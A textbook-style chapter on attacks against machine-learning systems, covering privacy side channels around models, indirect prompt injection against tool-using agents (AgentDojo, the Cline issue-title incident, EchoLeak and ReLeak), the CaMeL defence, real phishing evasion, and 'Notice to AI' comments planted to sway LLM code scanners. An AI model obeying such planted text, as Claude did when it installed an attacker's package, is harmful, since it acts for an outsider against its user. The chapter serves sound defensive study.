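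Most research on machine learning privacy also treats the model by itself. A common test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) instead examines four kinds of components around the model. Each is useful but can leak information that the model alone would not.

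| Component | Its job | What an attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training data filter | Removes duplicates or suspicious records | Whether a particular record was in the data |
| Input preprocessor | Splits text into tokens and cuts off what doesn't fit | The list of tokens, which may include rare names |
| Output filter | Blocks replies that copy the training data | Text from the training data |
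| Query filter | Rejects inputs that look like part of an attack | What other users have submitted |

Suppose the imaginary image-sharing site trains its violence detector on pictures that users have labelled. Someone has a photograph of an injured protester and wants to know whether the site's collection includes it. They submit a copy with the wrong label, "harmless". Before training, the site deletes every picture that occurs more than once.

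If the photograph was already in the collection, the site deletes both copies, and the detector never learns the wrong label. If it wasn't, the planted copy stays, and the detector learns to label the photograph harmless. The attacker then submits the photograph to the trained detector. A confident "harmless" means the original was absent from the collection, and "violent" means it was present.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this attack on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. It identified 98.0% of the pictures that were in the data while wrongly identifying 0.01% of those that weren't. A standard attack without planted copies found 2.7% at the same error rate. When duplicates weren't removed, an attack with eight mislabelled copies found 6.3%. Developers often remove duplicates to protect privacy, because models are more likely to memorise repeated records, but here removing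 them made a targeted attack far easier.

Many systems keep one copy from each set of duplicates instead of deleting them all. The planted copy then survives half the time even when the original is present, and the success rate falls to 40.9%. If the system also removes near-duplicates, the attacker can do better with several altered copies. Suppose the system treats two pictures as duplicates when their similarity is at least 0.9, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. The attacker makes eight pictures that each have a similarity of 0.9 to the original but only $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to one another. If the original is present, its similarity to all eight links them into one group, and the system keeps only one picture from that group. Without the original, no two planted pictures count as duplicates, so all eight survive. With this version, the attacker found 90.4% of the pictures.

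The attacker must already have the picture and be able to add others to the training data, so this attack can't reveal an unknown photograph. It can still do harm when the presence of someone's record in a collection is sensitive, as with medical images. Debenedetti and colleagues nevertheless recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in creates greater privacy risks.

### Why a mathematical guarantee can fail

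Some developers protect training data with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result. Leaving aside a small allowance for failure, a training method $M$ satisfies this condition:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The data sets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one record, and $S$ is any set of possible trained models. Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy loss, not the size of a perturbation. If $\varepsilon = 1$, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely.

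The usual privacy calculation starts from the data that enter the training program. But if a filter removes duplicates first, adding one record to the original collection can change many records in the filtered one. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-duplicates of a single picture, so that whether the picture was present determined whether the filter kept nearly all of them. The filtered data sets with and without the picture differed in about 256 records, although the guarantee covered a difference of only one.

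When the calculated privacy loss was 1, the attack showed that the true loss was at least 7.5, which allows one record to make an outcome about 1,800 times as likely. When the calculated loss was 3, the true loss was at least 22. The guarantee is mathematically correct for the training program, but a developer who quotes it for the whole system makes a false claim. A correct calculation for the whole system would have to include the filter.

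### What a filter reveals by blocking

Even the step that splits text into tokens for a language model can leak data. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and the system cuts the earliest text when the input is too long. Debenedetti and colleagues stated a fact, repeated a string many times, and then asked about the fact. They chose the number of repetitions so that the fact would stay in view if the string was a single token and be cut if it was two. The model's answer showed whether the string was a single token. With about 820 million such queries, they recovered the full vocabulary of the older model GPT-2, including the names of Reddit users who appeared often in its training data. For a particular text, the same method needs only about 30,000 queries per megabyte.

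Output filters can reveal much more sensitive text. Some products block any reply that repeats a passage from the training data. If such a filter works perfectly, any passage the model produces was not in the data. Failure to produce a passage is weaker evidence that it was in the data, because the model may have had no reason to write it. An attacker can remove most of this doubt by repeating the passage many times in the prompt and stopping just before the end of the last copy. A capable model will normally complete the pattern, so if it doesn't, the filter has probably blocked the ending.

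The attacker can extend this method to unknown text. They start with a known beginning, such as the standard header of a cryptographic key file, try the possible next tokens, keep the one that the filter blocks, and repeat. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated such a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of public language models, and added 1,000 secret keys to the filter's list. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys with an average of about 340,000 queries, which would take four days at one query per second.

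The models had never trained on these keys, which existed only in the filter's list, so even a model that memorises nothing would have leaked them. A less accurate filter would have made the attack harder, so an operator who judged the filter only by how much copying it stopped would miss the leak.

A test on GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, shows that the method can work without inside knowledge of the product. Debenedetti and colleagues took successive additions to a popular software project and checked which ones Copilot could complete with its filter switched on. Copilot could produce all the code from after October 2021 but not all the older code, so they concluded that its developers had last collected training data that month. This matches the date for other OpenAI models of the time. The test did little harm because the data were public, and finding a date is much easier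 than recovering a secret key.

Query filters can leak information about other users' inputs. An attacker who can't see inside a model often has to submit many slightly different versions of one picture, and a filter can detect that they are similar. If the filter keeps a separate history for each account, the attacker can avoid detection by spreading the queries over several accounts. One published defence therefore compares each new picture with those from all users and rejects it if it resembles an earlier one. A rejection can then reveal that another user submitted a similar picture.

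Anyone with a copy of a picture can find out whether somebody else has submitted it. An employer who suspects a leak could upload the leaked photograph to see whether the site rejects it. Debenedetti and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 pictures that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't, and it classified all of them correctly. Someone could also block a picture by submitting it first. Changing the size of the history doesn't remove the conflict, because a shared history reveals other people's queries and separate histories let attackers evade detection by opening new accounts.

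### What response times reveal

A system can leak prompts even without a filter. Many requests to a language model begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. Providers cache the intermediate calculations for this text and reuse them when a new request begins the same way, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner.

If different customers share the cache, an attacker can guess the beginning of someone's prompt, submit it and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that the guess was right, and the attacker can then extend it piece by piece. *CacheProbe* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had shown this to be feasible across major providers. As with the query filter, the attacker learns about someone else's input from how the system handles a matching one. The attack doesn't use the model's answers, so the model's accuracy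 and robustness don't affect it.

Guessing is easier when most of a prompt follows a familiar form. In tests for *CacheSolidarity* (2026), a language model could recover the secrets in up to 52.5% of the prompts that contained them. The time difference depends on the length of the shared beginning, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the system is. A leak that works on a lightly used laboratory system may therefore be hard to exploit on a busy service. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) cites studies of related leaks through network traffic and the number of tokens in a reply.

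Giving each customer a separate cache protects other people's prompts, but the provider must repeat calculations that customers could have shared. A smaller leak can also remain. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) notes that customers can learn details of the model's architecture by timing their own cached prompts, and that switching off the cache prevents this. A provider could instead delay replies to cached prompts so that they take as long as replies to uncached ones. Customers would lose the extra speed, but the provider would still save computing power.

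## Attacks that make an AI assistant act for an outsider

Many products now connect a language model to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, run a command or transfer money. Such an assistant, or agent, works with its user's permissions. An attacker whose text the agent reads can therefore try to make it use these tools on the attacker's behalf, as well as cause a refusal or a large bill.

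Misclassification poorly describes what this attacker wants. In one test case from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while the attacker plants text requesting the most expensive hotel in Paris. The tool call that books the Paris hotel would be correct if the user had asked for it, whereas "dog" is the wrong label for a picture of a cat no matter who asks. Some attacks do produce a wrong label. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* gives the example of an assistant that sorts security alerts and downgrades a serious one because of planted text. Other attacks need the assistant to take an action, such as sending the attacker a file.

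### From planted text to a tool call

To use a tool, a language model writes a request in an agreed format. The program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The model requests the messages, and the program pastes them in below the employee's question. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction to forward a contract. The model's input now contains the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the outsider's instruction as one run of text. If the model responds with a request to send the contract, the program sends it from the employee's account. The mail server accepts this as a valid request from a logged-in employee.

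Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the assistant. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models having no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but an attacker can write the same markers. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan as saying that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges".

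A similar problem exists in much older software. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it on their behalf. For example, a printing program may have permission to write to a company's billing records so that it can charge for each job. If a user without that permission tells the program to save a document under the billing file's name, the program overwrites the records.

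The usual remedy is to check the permissions of whoever made the request. This is difficult with an assistant because, although the mail program records who sent each message, the model's output doesn't record which message led to the tool call.

### A bug report and a rogue release

Cline is an AI coding tool with millions of installations. In December 2025 its developers set up an automated job in which Claude sorted new GitHub issues, which are public bug reports that anyone with a GitHub account can file. The job copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run commands on the machine running the job.

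Security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) how a title disguised as an error message could get Claude to install an attacker's software package. When Khan tried this on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time. Installing a package can run a script inside it, which Claude had no chance to inspect.

The machine had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache of saved files with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones and wait for the nightly job to load them. That job held the tokens, or digital keys, for publishing new versions.

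| Step | What made it possible | Type of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's title enters Claude's prompt | Any GitHub user could start the job | Permissions |
| Claude installs the package | Claude followed the title | Model |
| The package runs a script | Claude could run commands | Permissions |
| Altered files enter the nightly job | The two jobs shared a cache | Ordinary software |
| The attacker can publish the main product | The nightly tokens worked for it too | Permissions |
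| A token still works after the discovery | Cline deleted the wrong one | Human error |

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply and published it on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the job within 30 minutes but left one exposed token active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline found no malicious code in the release, so the attacker did much less harm than they could have.

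Khan calls an issue title the attacker's most obvious way in but couldn't confirm that the attacker used one. Unusual failures in the nightly job from 31 January suggest that someone had tampered with the cache, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists several test issues that a suspicious account opened and closed the same day. This evidence is circumstantial but fits Khan's explanation.

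Only one of the six steps depended on the model's behaviour. Claude could have stopped this route by ignoring the title, but denying the job permission to run commands or keeping the cache out of the release process would also have stopped it. Cline concluded that the original arrangement had been "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It repaired the surrounding system by removing the AI job and the caches and replacing the long-lived tokens it used to publish its command-line program.

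### Data that leaves inside a web address

An attacker who wants data also needs a way to get it out. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files, had all three when the security team Aim Labs examined it in January 2025.

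*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an email worded as an ordinary request to its human reader, which gets it past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the email's instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image.

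The remaining steps relied on ordinary software. A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers missed one of the standard ways of writing a link. The employee's browser then tried to load the image automatically, which would send the address, and the secrets in it, to the attacker's server. Microsoft allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the attacker could use it as a relay. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image.

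Microsoft fixed the problem by May 2025, and Aim Labs (2025) knew of no affected customers. But researchers kept finding similar chains. *SearchLeak* (Taler, June 2026) combined a new way of getting instructions into Copilot with two traditional web bugs, although the victim had to click once. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) described three more attacks that needed no click. They sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file and a piece of code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The image route again relayed data through a Microsoft service, this time Bing, as Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

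Salesforce made a related mistake with its own assistant. Its list of approved sites included an expired domain, and Willison recounts how researchers registered it and received customer data there. Ordinary software is easier to repair than a model because a developer can correct a list or a filter and know exactly what has changed, but the Copilot cases show that blocking one way for data to leak doesn't reveal the others.

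### Scoring the attacker and the user separately

A test of an assistant has to keep track of two goals, because the user also wants something done. AgentDojo has four simulated environments: an office, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. It combines each user task in an environment with each attacker goal there, which gives

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

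test cases. After each run, a short program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether, for example, money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the assistant might hijack the judge too.

Each case can end in four ways:

| | Attacker's goal achieved | Attacker's goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **User's task completed** | Hidden hijacking | Normal service |
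| **User's task not completed** | Open hijacking | Disruption |

AgentDojo's "targeted attack success rate" is the share of attacked cases in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. "Utility under attack" is the share in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. These two figures needn't add up to 100%, because in some cases the assistant completes neither task. "Benign utility" is the share of user tasks that the assistant completes when nobody attacks.

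In 2024 the models completed less than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. Adding a separate detector reduced the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's inability to do that task rather than resistance to the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can check for this by giving the model the attacker's task as an ordinary request.

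Disruption needs attention because an attack can keep an assistant from completing the user's task even when it fails to produce the action the attacker intended. That is enough for an attacker who only wants sabotage. In *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, compared with 41.9% for a small Gemini model. But the share of user tasks that Haiku completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. Even if every successful attack also ruined the user's task, that would explain only 8.4 points of the 22.4-point drop, assuming the same mix of tasks with and without attacks. So in at least 14% of runs, the attack failed to produce the intended action but still kept Haiku from completing the user's task.

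The measured completion rate also depends heavily on the judge. Without any attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of the *INFUSE* tasks according to a language model judge but only 37.5% according to executable tests. This 40-point gap is much larger than the effect of the attacks, which lowered the two figures to 62.6% and 31.7%.

A hijacking attack can look mild if the assistant still completes the user's task, but the user is then less likely to notice it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) presents an attack designed to return the assistant to the user's task after the hijacking. On Llama 3.3, it succeeded about as often as an older attack, but the rate at which the assistant completed the user's task was 11.4 percentage points higher.

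Developers have begun to report attacker success for their own models. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan planted text in 85 recorded sessions with coding and personal assistants, in places where an outsider could have put it. An attack succeeded if the model carried out the attacker's assigned objective. The report warns against comparing models on this test, because Gray Swan had trained its attacking program against Claude. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) mentions another benchmark, WASP, that separates partial progress from a completed attack, which can distinguish an assistant that never follows the planted text from one that follows it but fails to finish.

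### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL (Debenedetti and others, 2025) is a design that limits what planted text can do even when it fools a model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a small program. A "quarantined" model reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where every piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

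Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Bob's note. The plan is to open the note, have the quarantined model extract the address, fetch the minutes and send them. If an attacker has added a sentence to the note asking for the payroll file, the assistant won't send it, because no step in the plan fetches that file. The attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the note, and a rule that minutes may go only to colleagues would stop the email.

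CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan or change its logic, however badly it misleads the quarantined model. Researchers call this control flow integrity. The guarantee doesn't cover the data that fill in the plan, such as the address. Protecting that data depends on rules that somebody has to write. If the employee had asked only for a summary of the note, the attacker could also have made the summary false without breaking any rule about tools.

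According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out a weakness in the implementation, which uses a restricted version of Python for its plans. Some of Python's flexible features make it hard to prove where information can flow.

CaMeL hampers assistants much more when they operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These assistants normally look again after every action, but CaMeL's planner must not see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch of the plan for each thing that might appear, such as a cookie notice. The average plan grew to 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of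 everyday computer tasks, the protected system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, though it improved some smaller open-source models by up to 19%.

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that the guarantee doesn't prevent, because every action the assistant takes is part of the plan. A plan will often include a step that finds the cookie notice and closes it. The attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, the quarantined model returns the advertisement's position, and the assistant clicks through to the attacker's website. Rules are of little help, because the position of a click doesn't show what is being clicked.

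In a second version, the researchers used gradients to alter the advertisement's pixels so that the model would misread the screen. This is a traditional adversarial example, and a more robust model would probably help. CaMeL stops planted instructions from adding actions, but an attacker can still exploit the model's misreading of the screen.

The design doesn't work for some tasks. If a user asks the assistant to follow an attached checklist, the necessary steps are in untrusted text that the planner can't read, so it can't write the plan.

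### Whether obeying is an error

Many researchers consider it an error when a model obeys a planted instruction. The developer wants the model to follow the user and treat retrieved text as information, so the correct response is to ignore the instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues write that AgentDojo measures "the adversarial robustness of AI agents", and expected that stopping stronger attacks would require models far better at distinguishing instructions from data. On this view, a tester should search for the planted text that works best and count how often the model obeys. *NetInjectBench* (2026) specifies the correct response for assistants that manage computer networks. They must not take an action if the only authorisation for it appears in untrusted text.

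The opposing view is that the model often lacks the information to separate legitimate instructions from malicious ones. People want assistants to follow some instructions written by others, such as the installation steps in a project's documentation. AgentDyn, a benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes helpful third-party instructions, so a model can't do well by ignoring all of them. An installation step from the project's maintainer may be identical to one from an attacker, and the text alone may not show who wrote it or whether the user would allow it. If so, the mistake was to let a program act with the user's full authority on text that strangers can write. A tester should then assume that the model will follow an attacker's instructions, and find out how much damage could result.

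Neither view fits every case. Claude's task was to sort Cline's bug reports, so installing a package because the title of a stranger's report mentioned one was clearly an error, even though the title was disguised. It is much harder to judge whether an assistant makes an error when it follows a step in the documentation.

Counting errors is still useful because the *INFUSE* results show that models differ a lot. But a low error count offers little protection when attempts take little effort or attackers adapt to the defence. Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in security. If a model obeyed one planted title in a hundred, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who filed 100 bug reports would have a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once.

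A test can be simpler to run if it assumes the assistant will obey the attacker. Instead of writing malicious titles for bug reports, one of Cline's developers could have logged in to the machine that sorted the reports, with the same permissions as Claude, and tried to reach the publishing tokens.

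## What attackers have been observed to do

Researchers devised most of the attacks described so far. In many of them, a program optimises an input by searching, often with gradients, for the changes that work best against a model. Criminals may not need to do this. Someone who builds fake login pages for a living may already know what gets past a filter, or may find a way to reach victims that avoids it. If most attackers work this way, a model's resistance to optimised inputs is a poor guide to the losses its owner should expect.

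At a research seminar in July 2022, several participants from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They then examined data from companies.

### Phishing pages near a detector's threshold

A well-known security company gave the researchers data from its phishing detector, a deep learning system in commercial use. In July 2022 alone, the detector scored about 9,000 phishing pages so close to its threshold that experts had to judge them by hand. The researchers also reviewed these pages and found that the vast majority resembled nothing in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades, such as stretching a company's logo or changing the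 style of its name.

Not all of these 9,000 pages were necessarily successful attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues write only that the detector was "uncertain" about them, although *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a user study that reuses 100 of the pages, describes them as having evaded the detector. An unfamiliar page also need not be a deliberate attempt at evasion, since a phisher who imitates a bank that the training data didn't cover will produce one even without knowing that the detector exists.

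Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, used a much larger collection, 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They tested research detectors that compare a page's logo or general appearance with those of known brands. For each of six detectors, they picked 1,000 missed pages at random and examined them by hand to find out why they were missed. The table shows the results for the four detectors that rely on logos.

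| What the missed pages had | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | PhishZoo | Involution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible change of some kind | 55.5% | 73.6% | 35.1% | 76.0% |
| of which: an outdated logo | 15.4% | 19.4% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| of which: a recoloured logo | 5.2% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| of which: no logo | 4.4% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| A logo much like the genuine one | 44.5% | 26.4% | 64.9% | 24.0% |

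Some of these failures are easy to repair. When Ji and colleagues added 103 images to Phishpedia's list of 3,064 reference logos, its detection rate for brands on the list rose from 74% to 88%.

The last row is harder to interpret, because an optimised perturbation would also produce a logo that looks right to a person but the detector fails to match. The researchers measured the structural similarity of 934 such logos to reference logos, on a scale where identical images score 1, and about 93% scored below 0.7. A slightly perturbed copy would normally score much higher, so most of these pages probably used a different version of the logo, although resizing or shifting an image can also lower the score.

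Emails offer better evidence that attackers adapt to defences on purpose. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied messages that had passed every filter at five companies in 2024 before an employee reported them. Experts confirmed 5,181 of these as malicious. Half of those contained no link or other web content, so a detector of phishing pages would have had nothing to examine. In a typical one, the sender claimed to be from a partner company's billing department and pressed the recipient to reply.

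When an email led to a fake login page, the phisher had typically registered the website's domain about 24 days earlier. Spammers used to send their messages soon after setting up a site, and many filters now distrust new domains, so the wait is probably a response to the filters. Waiting works without causing an error, since the filter still has the domain's correct age. Other phishers put the link in a QR code, which employees scan with personal phones that the company doesn't protect. Some showed a harmless page to any visitor that seemed to be an automated scanner.

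These phishers clearly knew how email security works, but nothing they did required searching for a model's mistakes. However, the sample contains only emails that an employee recognised as phishing, so it would miss any attack that fooled both the filters and the employee.

### Four layers between a spammer and Facebook's users

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The early layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to study the detector by sending it many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision takes several layers into account and is delayed, so spammers can learn little from it.

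Defeating the deep learning model may help a spammer less than it seems. As a made-up example, suppose that each of the four layers independently stops 80% of the spam that reaches it, so that $0.2^4 = 0.16\%$ of all spam gets through. A perfect attack on the last layer would raise this to $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$, five times as much. The spammer could get the same result by sending five times as many posts, which may well be cheaper. The attack would be worth more if it also fooled some of the earlier layers.

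Facebook's figures on fake accounts suggest that most abuse there is crude. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration. According to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts*, hand-written rules and machine learning block many accounts before they become active, while a newer learning system looks for those already in use.

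But counting accounts gives the most weight to whoever registers the most, and a few skilled attackers could cause much of the remaining harm. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the small share of malicious actions that get past the spam detector require "huge effort", but they don't describe that effort. Facebook's engineers had long regarded their opponents as capable. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes attackers with ample funds, skilled full-time workers and networks of hijacked computers. If such attackers use simple methods, they probably do so because those methods are profitable, not because they lack the means to use others.

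### What a query count leaves out

The third set of data comes from the 2021 phishing contest mentioned earlier. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), contestants were given phishing pages and had to change the HTML code so that the pages looked the same but machine learning detectors accepted them. Contestants had only black-box access to the detectors, and teams ranked higher if they used fewer queries.

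The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was the first of the top four to submit its solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages.

A fuller measure of cost than the number of queries would be

$$C = q\,c_q + h\,w + e$$

where $q$ is the number of queries, $c_q$ the cost of each, $h$ the hours of work, $w$ the value of an hour, and $e$ other expenses such as computing. Suppose that a query costs one cent and an hour of skilled work costs $50. The winners' 288 fewer queries then save $2.88, which pays for about three and a half minutes of work. If they spent even an extra hour to save those queries, their attack was the more expensive one.

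The query count could be a good measure under other conditions. If the attacker lost a one-dollar account with every query, the 288 queries would cost as much as nearly six hours of work. A tester therefore has to know what a query costs on the product being tested, which depends on the product's price, its limits and how quickly it suspends suspicious users.

The contest can't show how many hours each team worked, because a team that submitted late may have started late. The rules also gave every team a reason to spend time saving queries. The contestants weren't criminals, either. Kaspersky, a security company, entered teams made up largely of data scientists. The result shows that expertise was enough to fool these detectors, but not that phishers work this way.

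An attack can also combine expertise and optimisation. For *Raze to the ground*, researchers used their knowledge of web pages to write a set of HTML changes that preserve a page's appearance and function. A program then chose which changes to apply, using only the detector's replies, and defeated leading detectors with 30 queries. The contest winners averaged 32 queries per page across ten pages. The comparison is rough because the detectors were different, but it suggests that a program given an expert's tricks can need about as few queries as the experts themselves.

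Low-effort attacks don't always work. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that the realistic changes it tested reduced the performance of phishing detectors by only 3% to 10%, and that the most realistic ones had no clear effect on some detectors.

### How much access outsiders have

Whether an attacker can optimise an input depends on what the product reveals. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024) surveyed 271 people who build or work with AI systems in industry. They asked what an outsider could do with one of each respondent's systems and compared the answers with the assumptions in research papers.

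Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that a white-box attacker could target. The conditions for a black-box attack existed in 34.6% of cases. Systems tended to allow outsiders either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most of the published attacks in the comparison needed a number in between.

| Number of queries | Systems that allow an outsider this many | Published black-box attacks that need this many |
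|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining respondents didn't answer this question. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible on about 24% of the systems ($7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6$). Reducing the number to 100 would add only the 4.8% in the row above, although researchers would regard a tenfold reduction as a considerable advance. An attack that needs only a handful of queries could be possible on up to another 15.5%.

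The survey also found that 37.8% of respondents relied on a domain expert when building their system. Grosse and colleagues suggest that attackers may need similar knowledge, for example of which changes leave a medical record or a financial transaction believable.

Respondents reported only the access they knew about. An attacker may find another way in, or get around a query limit by opening more accounts. Most respondents worked for employers based in Europe or North America. The survey also left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT, and a company that puts a chatbot on its website usually has to let strangers send it text. The figures therefore describe traditional machine learning systems better than the assistants that have spread since.

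Even where outsiders can send queries, published success rates may be too high. Studies of black-box attacks on image classifiers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, argues that several common mistakes inflate such results and that the attacks work less well on real cloud services.

Attackers have especially limited access to the model in network intrusion detection, where software watches traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical there because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. It also repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. This is a good reason to expect few such attacks, but the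 paper did not search for them itself.

### Notices addressed to AI scanners

Companies now use language models to check code, so attackers have a new way to influence a detector, which is to write messages to it. Some malware authors include text meant to make AI scanners refuse to continue. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare (2026) found another method in scripts that customers were running on its network. One script contained thousands of lines of "Notice to AI" comments, in several languages, meant to convince automated reviewers that the code was legitimate. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so their only purpose was to influence a reader.

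Cloudflare then tested the method with 18,400 calls to seven language models. Its researchers inserted up to 1,000 such comments at random places in 100 scripts that they knew to be malicious or abusive. The table shows how often the models recognised the scripts.

| File size | Scripts | Detected without comments | Detected with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
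| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Weighted by the number of scripts, the average detection rate is about 67% in both columns. The comments lowered the rate from 90% to 67% for one of the cheaper models, but for most of the others they made little difference or raised it. File size had a much larger effect on detection than the comments did.

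Cloudflare also reports that the comments were most effective when they made up less than 1% of a file. The models detected 53% of those scripts, compared with at least 98% when comments filled more than a quarter of the file. File size probably explains much of this difference too. Twenty comments make up a tiny share of a file only when the file is large, and the models missed most of the largest files even without comments. Comments can easily fill a quarter of a small file, but the models caught nearly all small files anyway.

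The largest files contained a little harmful code among legitimate software libraries. Cloudflare considers this a better way to hide code than any written notice, but programmers also bundle libraries for convenience, so the attackers may not have intended it as a disguise. Cloudflare also had to shorten 47 scripts to fit the models' input limits. If that cut the harmful part of a script, a model that labeled the rest harmless was correct about the text it received.

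The attacker who put thousands of lines of notices in the real script was apparently guessing that they would help it evade detection, and probably guessed wrong. In the test, adding 1,000 comments raised the detection rate of five of the seven models. The attacker might have discovered this by querying a similar model a few times, though outsiders don't know which scanner the script was meant to evade.

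Even a failed attempt at persuasion could help an attacker. When a script contained 1,000 or more comments, some leading models returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. If a scanner blocks scripts only after a clear "malicious" verdict, such a script gets through even though no model labeled it safe. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model processes the code, which solves both this problem and the persuasion problem.

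### Whether anyone would notice an optimised attack

Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of real attackers using gradients, but they do not claim to have shown that attackers never do. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". How much the lack of evidence means depends on how likely they were to recognise such an attack.

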